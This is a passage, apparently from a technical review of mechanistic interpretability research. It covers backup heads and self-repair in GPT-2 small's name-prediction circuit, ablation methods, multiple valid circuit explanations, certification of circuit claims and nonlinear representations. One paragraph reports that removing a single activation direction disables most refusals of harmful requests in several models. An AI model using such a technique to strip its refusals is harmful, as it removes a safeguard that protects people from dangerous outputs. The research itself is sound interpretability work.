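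Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the claim that the correlation showed reading and writing to be coupled. These scores can't settle whether the two are coupled or separate. Cross-task faithfulness avoids this problem because it doesn't correlate two scores from the same output. However, the copy circuit's 0.64 on swap prompts shows that shared answers can cause a similar problem.

As a next step, Saldaña Ulloa suggests either scoring longer generated texts against a reference or training a test model to have separate pathways for reading and writing. If a pair of scores is valid, ablating one pathway in such a model should lower only one of them. The scores a − b and a − c would probably fail this check, since ablations that lower a tend to lower both.

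## Name prediction in GPT-2 small and its backup heads

Researchers don't know any pathway in a pretrained model in advance, but the heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" are close to a known pathway. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced them in detail in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They named the task *indirect object identification* because the answer, Mary, is the indirect object of "gave". Researchers still disagree about whether the circuit's backup heads are a reserve or were already opposing the answer.

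### From the repeated name to the answer

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. On sentences made by filling 15 templates with random names, it gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with *path patching*. This replaces a head's output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along chosen paths, such as the direct path from the head to the logits. It can therefore distinguish heads that write the answer from heads that only influence other heads. The resulting circuit has 26 heads, which work as follows:

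1. *Previous-token heads* record at "went" that the token before it was "John".
2. *Duplicate-token heads* at the second "John" attend to the first one. *Induction heads* at the same position attend to "went", which they find through the record from step 1. Both signal that "John" is a repeat and where it occurred before.
3. *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) carry this signal to the final "to". There they change the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John".
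4. *Name movers* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.
5. *Negative name movers* also attend to the names but lower their logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging keeps the loss down when the model is wrong.
6. *Backup name movers* take over the copying if the name movers are missing.

The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head within it, both counted from zero. When Wang and colleagues applied these heads' copying weights to a name, the same name was among the top five outputs over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

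The signal in steps 2 and 3 mostly encodes position. Changing the position information in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. The circuit therefore relies mainly on a pointer to the first "John", much like the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found in a larger model.

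If the model works by excluding repeated names, it should make more mistakes when the correct name is repeated too. It preferred the wrong name 23% of the time when the prompt included an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", but only 0.4% of the time when the extra sentence was about John instead.

### What a faithful circuit left out

The circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues set the outputs of all other heads to their averages. They left every MLP layer running, so the 87% is the score of the circuit's 26 heads together with all the MLP layers. The model fails at the task if all MLP layers after the first are ablated.

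A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. Faithfulness therefore gave no reason to include the backup heads. To detect such omissions, Wang and colleagues proposed a test of *completeness*, in which one removes the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

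The test removes the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and from the full model, then compares their average logit differences, F. If the circuit lacks a backup, removing the name movers should harm it much more than the model. The 26-head circuit passed when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search that chose K one head at a time to maximize the gap in F found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So the circuit still omits something that the model can use.

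### How ablation revealed the backups

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they ablated all the name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching in the ablated model and labelled the eight heads with the largest direct effect as backups. In the intact model, four of these resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two copied the subject. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups arose because of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so favours networks with spare parts.

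*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They ablated whole layers while the model recalled facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the top answer's logit with the fall in that logit when they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, although it should have been at least as large because ablation also disrupts later layers. In their examples, ablating one attention layer, such as layer 18, caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. They named this the *Hydra effect*. Some late MLP layers that normally lowered the top answer's logit also lowered it less after the ablation.

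Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the study to single heads and ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes ablating a helpful head even improved the prediction.

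Part of the effect needs no other head or neuron to respond. As in the pruned sparse models, ablation usually shortens the residual stream, and the final layer normalisation then scales up what remains. If it divides by S before the ablation and by S′ afterwards, and nothing else changes,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling is enough to produce almost all the self-repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation might account for 30% of self-repair. They trace another part to small sets of MLP neurons, different for each prompt, that normally erase some of what earlier components write and have less to erase when a head is ablated. They conclude that self-repair probably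 has no single explanation.

### Ablating a head twice

An intact model gives little warning of which heads will compensate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore measure each head with and without the name movers:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate head alone and record the change in the logits.
3. Ablate all the name movers together and record the logits as a new baseline.
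4. With the name movers still ablated, ablate each candidate again and record the change from the new baseline.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

The size of a change is

size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is that token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. A head with a size of 0.01 in step 2 and 0.09 in step 4 scores 0.08, while a head with 0.5 both times scores zero, however important it is. The difference between the two changes, before taking sizes, is the interaction between the head and the name movers with its sign reversed.

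Gong and colleagues tested the ranking on the eight documented backups among 141 candidates. The area under the ROC curve was 0.941, against 0.603 for ranking by single ablation. That comparison used zero ablation. Other replacement values helped both methods, single ablation more:

| Replacement | Single ablation | Conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Average | 0.753 | 0.974 |
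| Value from another prompt or position | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random, with matched mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

Even with a score of 0.941, only four of the top eight heads on the list, and about six of the top 20, were documented backups.

The method also had an advantage because Gong and colleagues supplied the three name movers in advance. One of the three would have been enough (0.94), but sets of three other heads that did similar damage at similar depth scored only about 0.40. Adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the score to 0.74. On a new task, a researcher would first have to find the main heads by other means.

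The answer key is not fully independent either, since Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their effects after the same kind of ablation. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second key of five heads from attention patterns, copying weights and direct effects in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this key, and single ablation scored 0.444. But the second key also shows that someone who knows what to look for can find likely backups in an intact model. Ranking heads only by their attention to the correct name scored 0.96 on the original key.

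No backup heads are documented outside this circuit, so Gong and colleagues could not check their score against known ones. They instead measured how much each head contributed to the repair, in twelve tests covering four kinds of removed heads. The rank correlation between this contribution and their score was positive in eleven of the tests but averaged only 0.12.

### Where the compensation comes from

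The name movers and the backups are redundant. On the template that Gong and colleagues used, the intact logit difference was 2.57. Ablating the name movers lowered it to 2.29, ablating the backups lowered it to 2.27, and ablating both lowered it to 1.27. The interaction is therefore 2.57 − 2.29 − 2.27 + 1.27 = −0.72. About half the logit difference remains when all eleven heads are ablated, so other parts of the model must also contribute to it.

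Gong and colleagues also report how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backup heads' contribution rises by 1.11 and the other heads' by 1.17, so slightly more than half of the direct compensation comes from outside the backup set. Those other heads include the negative name movers, which could help just by suppressing the answer less.

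### Ablation as an uncontrolled dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works this way. On their account, the components that appear to compensate for an ablated component were already coupled to it in the intact model, and most of them opposed it. Ablation weakens the signal they oppose, so their opposition fades without any backup switching on.

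To test this, they vary the signal gradually. They take a pair of prompts with opposite answers and record the activation of the main component, or *core*, on each. Let a be its value on the current prompt and a′ its value on the partner. If a researcher replaces a with some value v, the *dose* is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

A dose of 1 leaves the core unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two answers, and −1 gives the core its value for the opposite answer. Two invented pairs show where the usual ablations land:

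| Value put in | Pair with a = 6, a′ = 2 | Pair with a = 4.5, a′ = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Dataset average (4.5) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Zero | −2 | −8 |

In the second pair, replacing the activation with the average changes nothing, while zero ablation goes far beyond reversing the signal. With resampling, the dose is near 1 if the donor prompt has the same answer and near −1 if it has the opposite answer. Researchers who think they are all removing the same signal may therefore be applying very different doses, even from one prompt to the next. For name mover 9.6, averaging gave a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for name mover 9.9. Ahmad and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that varying doses also explain why circuit searches depend on the type of ablation. This might bear on the misranked circuits of Geng and colleagues.

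Within that range, they find that the contribution of a later component r is close to a straight line:

contribution of r = own + γλ

They measure r's contribution as the drop in the model's preference for the right answer when r takes the value it has on the partner prompt, with the core held at a matching dose. The constant "own" is what r contributes at a dose of zero. They call r a *counterweight* if γ is negative, which means r contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and a *relay* if γ is positive, which means r passes the signal on.

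Ahmad and colleagues ran their main experiments on four instruction-tuned models that judged statements true or false. The core in each model was one or two neurons, which carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 in the intact model and +3.9 at the most extreme dose, so its opposition existed before any intervention. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false".

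### Seven heads out of ten

For name completion, they swapped the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured the ten heads of the circuit that lie in later layers:

| Head | Role given by Ahmad and colleagues | Slope γ (standard error) | Follows the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 (0.021) | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 (0.010) | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 (0.006) | Yes |
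| 11.6 | Backup | −0.058 (0.005) | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 (0.012) | Yes |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 (0.002) | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 (0.007) | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 (0.025) | No, curved |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 (0.007) | No, flat |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 (0.006) | No, flat |

All seven heads that follow the line are counterweights. Head 10.7 has by far the steepest slope, which fits earlier work showing that it suppresses whichever token the model is about to predict. When Ahmad and colleagues also swapped 10.7, the response of head 11.10 became straight, so the curve in 11.10's response seems to come from 10.7.

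The results cover fewer of the eight documented backup heads than the table suggests, because Gong and colleagues do not count head 11.6 among them. Of the eight, four follow the line, two show no clear response, and two could not be tested because they are in layer 9 with the swapped name movers. The count also depends on the analysis, since all ten heads pass under the reference convention of the true-or-false experiments.

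### Telling a reserve from a counterweight

A negative slope doesn't show that a head opposes the answer in the intact model. Gong and colleagues describe a toy network in which the logit of the correct name is q + (1 − q)b, where q is the main signal and b is the backup's activation. When q = 1, removing the backup changes nothing, and when q = 0, the backup supplies the whole answer. The backup is a perfect reserve, but its contribution, (1 − q)b, rises linearly as q falls, so it would count as a counterweight if judged by slope alone.

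Three measurements together would separate the possibilities:

| | Contribution in the intact model | Response as the main signal weakens | Effect of ablating the head once the main heads are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve that switches on | About zero | Flat, then a rise | Answer gets worse |
| Standing counterweight | Negative | Steady rise from the start | Little harm, unless its contribution has become positive |
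| Weak parallel route | Positive | Steady rise from the start | Answer gets worse |

The toy reserve would contribute zero at first, as in the first row, and then rise steadily, so its contribution in the intact model matters as much as the shape of its response.

On average, the eight backups fit the last row best. They add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model, and ablating one lowers it by about 0.05. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter, this drop grew from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The even increases support Ahmad and colleagues' claim that the response is proportional, although an average over eight heads could hide several that switch on at different points. The backups' positive contributions don't fit the idea that these heads had been opposing the answer, but head 10.7 does, because removing its direct effect from the intact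 model raises the logit difference.

Gong and colleagues also ablated the name movers while holding the backups at their intact outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so changes in those heads account for part of the repair. But this result doesn't distinguish between the accounts. Holding a counterweight at its intact output would also lower the logit difference, because it would keep opposing the answer at full strength.

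Head 10.6 is the best remaining candidate for a true reserve. Gong and colleagues give it as their example of a dormant backup, since its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are ablated. It barely responded in the dose experiment. Gong and colleagues also ablated name mover 10.0, but this can't have changed the output of 10.6, because heads in the same layer run in parallel. The final normalisation may explain some of the rise. In a separate test with normalisation held fixed, the backups kept about 81% of the growth in their ablation effects.

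The type of intervention may explain the rest. Zero ablation removes everything the name movers write, while the swap changes only what differs between the two names. Head 10.6 could be responding to the loss of something that both prompts share. One test would be to apply both interventions to the same two name movers, with normalisation fixed and the same measure of contribution. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't rule out a head that has almost no coupling in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation. They accept that such a head would contradict their account.

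## Equally accurate networks with different circuits

More than one account of GPT-2 small's backup heads fits much of the evidence, and the model is too large for anyone to check every possible account. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues therefore studied networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and count how many pass the usual tests.

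### Listing the explanations of a tiny network

Their main example computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues searched for its mechanism in both of the orders that researchers use:

- *Where-then-what*: They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations.
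- *What-then-where*: They wrote down formulas for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for neurons that matched the formula's intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.

A search starting from subnetworks found 85 error-free circuits with an average of 536 labellings each, giving 45,543 explanations in total. A search starting from only two formulas found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

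Another XOR network shows where such numbers come from. One neuron in its second layer has its lowest activation when the inputs differ, a middle value when both are 0, and its highest value when both are 1. If we count both the middle and highest values as "true", the neuron represents "the inputs are equal", and the output neuron can get the answer by negating it. If we count only the highest value as "true", the neuron represents "both inputs are 1", and the output neuron has to get the answer from the other neuron beside it in the second layer. Both accounts fit the activations perfectly, but they differ on which neuron carries the answer. Other labellings differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of inputs that never occurs.

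The counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. In this second network, four of 56 formulas matched perfectly, but all four are versions of "A or B, but not both". Two give the same neurons opposite labels ("A or B" in one, "neither A nor B" in the other), and the other two repeat a step. The algorithm's location in this network is more uncertain than the algorithm itself, because two different neurons match "A or B" equally well. The circuit search also counts a circuit separately from a larger one that contains it. Because the search deletes everything outside the circuit, it resembles zero ablation, which Geng and colleagues found to be a poor way to evaluate circuits.

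Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from formulas. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match to a formula. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers but could not search the rest of the network.

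### Which criteria narrow the choice, and whether it matters

Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A network that learns more tasks probably has less spare capacity for alternative circuits. Pretrained models learn many tasks, so they may also have fewer explanations, but they are far larger and may have more spare capacity.

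Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They see more promise in stricter causal tests, which require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out. The strictness loss in InterpBench enforces part of this requirement, one component at a time. Méloux and colleagues also suggest judging explanations by several independent criteria. They did not measure how many explanations would remain under either proposal.

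Perhaps an explanation doesn't need to be unique, as long as it correctly predicts what a network will do and how to change it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

The choice of circuit can matter for separability, though. Suppose a network has two valid circuits for task A, and only one shares a neuron with the circuit for task B. Whether A and B seem to use different components then depends on which circuit the search returned. The causal test avoids this problem because one can ablate a component and measure both tasks without choosing between circuits.

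### Counting the units that carry the answer

Méloux and colleagues found many explanations of one network. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues compared different networks that do the same task equally well. For each network, they looked for the smallest set of components that can carry the relevant information from one run to another.

He and colleagues began with 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence of binary digits one at a time and update a hidden state of six units. The networks had to output whether the number of ones so far was odd. In each test, a network read a three-digit base sequence and, separately, a three-digit donor sequence. The researchers copied some of the hidden units from the donor run into the base run, and the network then read three more digits. The swap succeeded if the answer was correct for the donor sequence followed by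 those digits. There were only 64 possible sets of units and 512 combinations of digits, so they could calculate every success rate exactly.

All 30 networks were 100% accurate. Ten networks needed two units for swaps to succeed more than 90% of the time, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Equally accurate networks can therefore differ in how many units carry the answer.

### Six models that complete names

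He and colleagues ran a similar name-prediction test on GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture. The base and donor prompts differ only in which name is repeated, so their answers are opposite. The swap copies the outputs of a set of attention heads at the last token, and it succeeds if the model then prefers the donor's answer.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads and thus far too many possible sets. He and colleagues took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts. A head that does little alone but a lot in combination could be missing from the 14, so they also tested all 10,296 pairs of the 144 heads. The table gives the highest success rate for each number of heads:

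| Model | One head | Two heads | Three heads | Heads needed for over 90% | Heads needed for over 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |

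The five seed models differ from one another only in their random training seed. They also differ from GPT-2 small in how they scale attention, so we can't attribute the contrast between three heads and two to the seed. The contrast does appear at any threshold between about 48% and 90%.

The differences among the seed models are more sensitive to the threshold. At 90% they all need two heads, and at 95% two of them need a third. Raising the threshold from 90% to 91% would add a head in GPT-2 small and in seeds 49 and 343. The number of heads needed can also change within a single model during training. In the second half, seed 21 went from needing two heads to three and back at the 95% threshold, although the best pair's success rate only moved between 93.7% and 96.3%.

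The seed models may be even more alike than the table suggests. In four of them, the best pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10, and in the fifth the heads are in layers 8 and 9. The head numbers within each layer differ between models, but this numbering is arbitrary.

In each seed model, only one pair of heads passes the 90% threshold, so the smallest set is unique, unlike in the XOR networks. But this set isn't the whole circuit, since the three heads in GPT-2 small are all S-inhibition heads, which perform only one step of the published circuit. He and colleagues count only the heads one has to swap to change the answer, which leaves out others that help compute it.

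### The minimum cost of a claim

In larger models, researchers can't test every prompt, so they estimate success rates from a sample. They often test many candidate circuits on the same prompts and check whether the best one clears the threshold. This favours candidates that did well on those prompts by chance. In the six models above, this method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

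He and colleagues instead use a *certificate*, a rule that decides after every intervention whether to stop and assert the claim. It must assert a false claim with a probability of at most α, however long the experiment runs. They prove that any certificate that is sure to assert a given true claim eventually needs, on average,

number of interventions ≥ log(1/α) / D*

D* is the average information that each intervention provides for ruling out the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false, when the experimenter chooses the interventions as well as possible. It is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. For α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, the minimum is log(20)/0.01, or about 300 interventions.

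Suppose the claim is that some set of at most three units succeeds more than 90% of the time. The nearest mechanism that makes it false is one in which the best set succeeds exactly 90% of the time. If the best set's true success rate is p and the threshold is τ, then

D* = p log(p/τ) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − τ))

With p = 0.94 and τ = 0.9, this is 0.0102. In a recurrent network with these values, the minimum was 293 interventions, while the median audit took 1,280. The audit took more than the minimum partly because the experimenter doesn't know in advance which set is best.

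Close to the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed to certify the claim. Certifying that two heads are enough in seed 21, where the best pair is six points above the threshold, took a median of 528 interventions. Doing the same for three heads in GPT-2 small, where the gap is half a point, took 93,916.

If D* is zero, no amount of data is enough. He and colleagues constructed two networks of four units, one with feedback connections and one without, whose outputs have identical probabilities two time steps after any input, so no number of input–output tests at that delay can distinguish them. Recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. They also prove that every recurrent network of the noisy binary kind they study has a counterpart without feedback that behaves identically at any chosen delay. The counterpart uses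 a new layer of units for each time step. Behaviour at a fixed delay therefore can't establish that such a network uses feedback.

### Audits of larger models

He and colleagues then audited seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks: completing names, recalling capitals and answering multiple-choice questions. For each of 16 combinations of model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot. They then recorded claims of the form "at most k heads are enough", with thresholds from 50% to 98%, and predicted how many interventions each would take. They ran the certificates afterwards, on newly drawn prompts.

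Certification succeeded for 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions per claim. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range. The three failures were all at the 98% threshold in the smallest model, where the best sets succeeded 98.0–98.1% of the time. On a separate sample of prompts, every certified set again exceeded its threshold.

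The high pass rate is weak evidence of how often models have small circuits, because He and colleagues registered a claim only if the pilot had already suggested that it was true. The audits mainly show that researchers can predict how much work it will take to test such a claim and then establish it with a known risk of error.

Showing that no smaller set is enough takes more work, because every smaller set has to be ruled out. Testing all pairs of heads in a model took roughly 110,000 to 330,000 interventions. Most pairs were ruled out after failing on their first two prompts, since a pair that works 90% of the time would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time. In six of the 16 combinations, the upper and lower limits were equal, which gave the exact number of heads needed. Recalling capitals takes exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but three in the versions with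 0.5 and 3 billion, although all three models are at least 99.9% accurate. Each exact number depends on two or three certificates, so its risk of error can be as high as 10–15%.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate that three heads are enough doesn't rule out other sets that work just as well, and He and colleagues did not count how many such sets exist in the larger models. The certificate also doesn't identify what the heads compute. Because the success rate is an average over prompts, different heads in the set might matter on different prompts. The model might also succeed without these heads, because other components could take over.

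The audit of refusals by He and colleagues has similar limits. They certified that removing a single direction from the residual stream stops most refusals in five models. The models originally refused 65–91% of harmful requests, and with the direction removed they refused at most 1.4% of 572 requests. He and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on one direction, but they certified only that some direction has this effect, and others may have it too. They counted a response as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a phrase such as "I cannot", so incoherent text would have counted as not refusing. Adding a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests, which is better evidence of a specific effect. Showing that refusal is separable would also require checking that removing the direction leaves the model's other abilities intact.

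### Guarantees for a stand-in model

These certificates hold for prompts drawn from fixed templates, and a mechanism might look different on a reworded prompt. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this for sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which stand in for parts of a model. They measured the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase, using intersection over union. In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the average overlap across layers from 1 to 0.37 for the autoencoders and 0.79 for the transcoders. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the averages were 0.13 and 0.54.

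Ladner and Althoff assume that a robust model would keep its dominant features when a sentence is paraphrased. GPT-2 isn't very robust, since its next-token prediction changed for 21% of the one-word replacements. Some of the changes in features may therefore accurately reflect changes in the model.

To measure the stand-in's own error, they used formal verification, which can prove a limit for every point in a continuous region instead of sampling from it. For a region of activations that covers the paraphrases of a sentence, they proved an upper limit on how far the stand-in's output can differ from that of the layer it replaces. In GPT-2, this limit was larger in later layers. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder to reduce the limit lowered it by about 90%, but they could still prove only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay the same. The guarantees cover one layer at a time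 because the verification method can't yet track a region of inputs through an entire language model.

Even a very tight limit on the difference between the stand-in's outputs and the model's wouldn't establish that the stand-in's features are also the model's. Outputs can match even when the neurons differ, as in the dense copy that Korznikov and colleagues made of a sparse layer.

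## Nonlinear codes and the choice of decomposition

The features of a stand-in model may not be those of the original model, and a similar doubt applies to the subspaces that DAS finds. DAS rotates a network's activations, so it can find only variables that lie along separate sets of directions. If a network encodes two variables in some other way, DAS will miss them, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent them separately. A more flexible map might find them, but it might also appear to find variables that the network never had.

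### Storing order by size

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) network reads a sequence one token at a time and stores all its memory of the sequence in a single state vector. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained such networks to read up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols and then repeat them in order. Each output token became the next input. Even the smallest networks, with 48 units, repeated 95% of sequences without error.

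In the smallest networks, Csordás and colleagues found that a token's vector has the same direction wherever the token occurs and that its position determines the vector's size, whereas one would expect the state to have a separate subspace for each position. They call the encoding they found an *onion representation* because the network recovers the sequence by peeling off the largest vector first.

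Suppose there are only two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The first item enters the state at full size and the second at 0.4 times full size, the ratio used in a toy model by Csordás and colleagues.

| String | State | First coordinate minus second |
|---|---|---|
| AA | (1.4, 0) | 1.4 |
| AB | (1, 0.4) | 0.6 |
| BA | (0.4, 1) | −0.6 |
| BB | (0, 1.4) | −1.4 |

To read out AB, the network picks the larger coordinate, which gives A. It then subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0, 0.4), so the larger coordinate now gives B. This also works for longer sequences if each scale is less than half the previous one, because the scales of all later items then add up to less than the current item's scale.

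An interchange intervention that changes only the second item, with AB as the base and BA as the source, should produce AA. The network reads the state as AA only if the number in the last column is above 1. But copying part of the source state, along any direction, leaves that number between 0.6 (the base's value) and −0.6 (the source's), so no rotation can make this swap work. A linear classifier can't read the second item either, because no cut-off separates the strings that end in A (1.4 and −0.6) from those that end in B (0.6 and −1.4).

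Someone who knows the code can still change the second item easily. Adding 0.4 × (A − B), or (0.4, −0.4), to the state for AB gives (1.4, 0), which is the state for AA. The two items are therefore separable in the sense that one can change either without changing the other, although neither has its own linear subspace.

### How the interventions fared

Csordás and colleagues first tried linear swaps, using a version of DAS that learns a rotation and which of the rotated dimensions belong to each position. When this failed in the smaller networks, they tried it on pairs of neighbouring tokens. They then looked at the gates, which control how much of each new token enters each dimension of the state. In the 64-unit networks, the gates gradually closed together as the sequence went on, so later tokens entered at a smaller scale.

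This suggested an intervention like the one in the example. To replace the token at position j, they changed the state as follows:

new state = old state + s × (vector for new token − vector for old token)

s = gγʲ + βj + b

Gradient descent fitted a vector for each symbol and values of g, γ, β and b for each dimension. The table gives the accuracy of each intervention, averaged over five training runs.

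| Intervention | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, pairs of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| By magnitude | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

With linear methods alone, a researcher would have found almost nothing in the networks with 48 or 64 units. Flexibility alone doesn't explain why the magnitude intervention succeeded there. For 64 units it has 2,176 learned parameters, about as many as the 2,016 of a rotation in 64 dimensions. When Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, so that the intervention couldn't learn how the scale changes with position, accuracy fell to 21%. They also trained networks that don't receive their own outputs and so can't peel off one layer at a time. With 64 units, the magnitude intervention reached only 41% on these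 networks, while the linear intervention for pairs reached 95%.

A general-purpose nonlinear tool would not have found the code either. An MLP trained to read the whole sequence from the 64-unit state got 4% of sequences right, and a linear classifier got 1%. A probe designed to remove one token at a time got 97%.

In the largest networks, both kinds of intervention work. Their gates close sharply and at different times in different dimensions, which suggests separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the magnitude intervention still succeeds because it can imitate such gates by using a different rate of decay in each dimension. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the network uses the code the intervention is based on.

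### Curved codes in pretrained transformers

Csordás and colleagues suspect that onion representations could also arise in transformers, but they tested only GRUs. They argue that language models also need to compress, because they represent an enormous number of features in a relatively small residual stream. But an onion representation allows recall only in order or in reverse order, and a transformer can use attention to look up an earlier token instead of packing a whole sequence into one vector. Ravfogel and colleagues did find that their small transformer encodes truth in the length of its state vector, but they found no evidence that Pythia does the same.

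There is better evidence for other nonlinear codes in pretrained models. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites Engels and others, who found the days of the week arranged in a circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found numbers arranged in a helix. It also cites White and others, whose nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure better than a linear one did.

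The circle is easier for linear methods to handle than the onion. It lies in a plane, so a search for a single direction would miss part of it, but DAS with a two-dimensional subspace could still swap one day for another.

### When the map does the work

The obvious remedy is to replace the rotation with a nonlinear alignment map. Sutter and colleagues prove that, without any limit on the map, the test becomes meaningless. Any algorithm that solves a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

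- One can list the possible inputs, even if the list is infinite, as it is for strings of text.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

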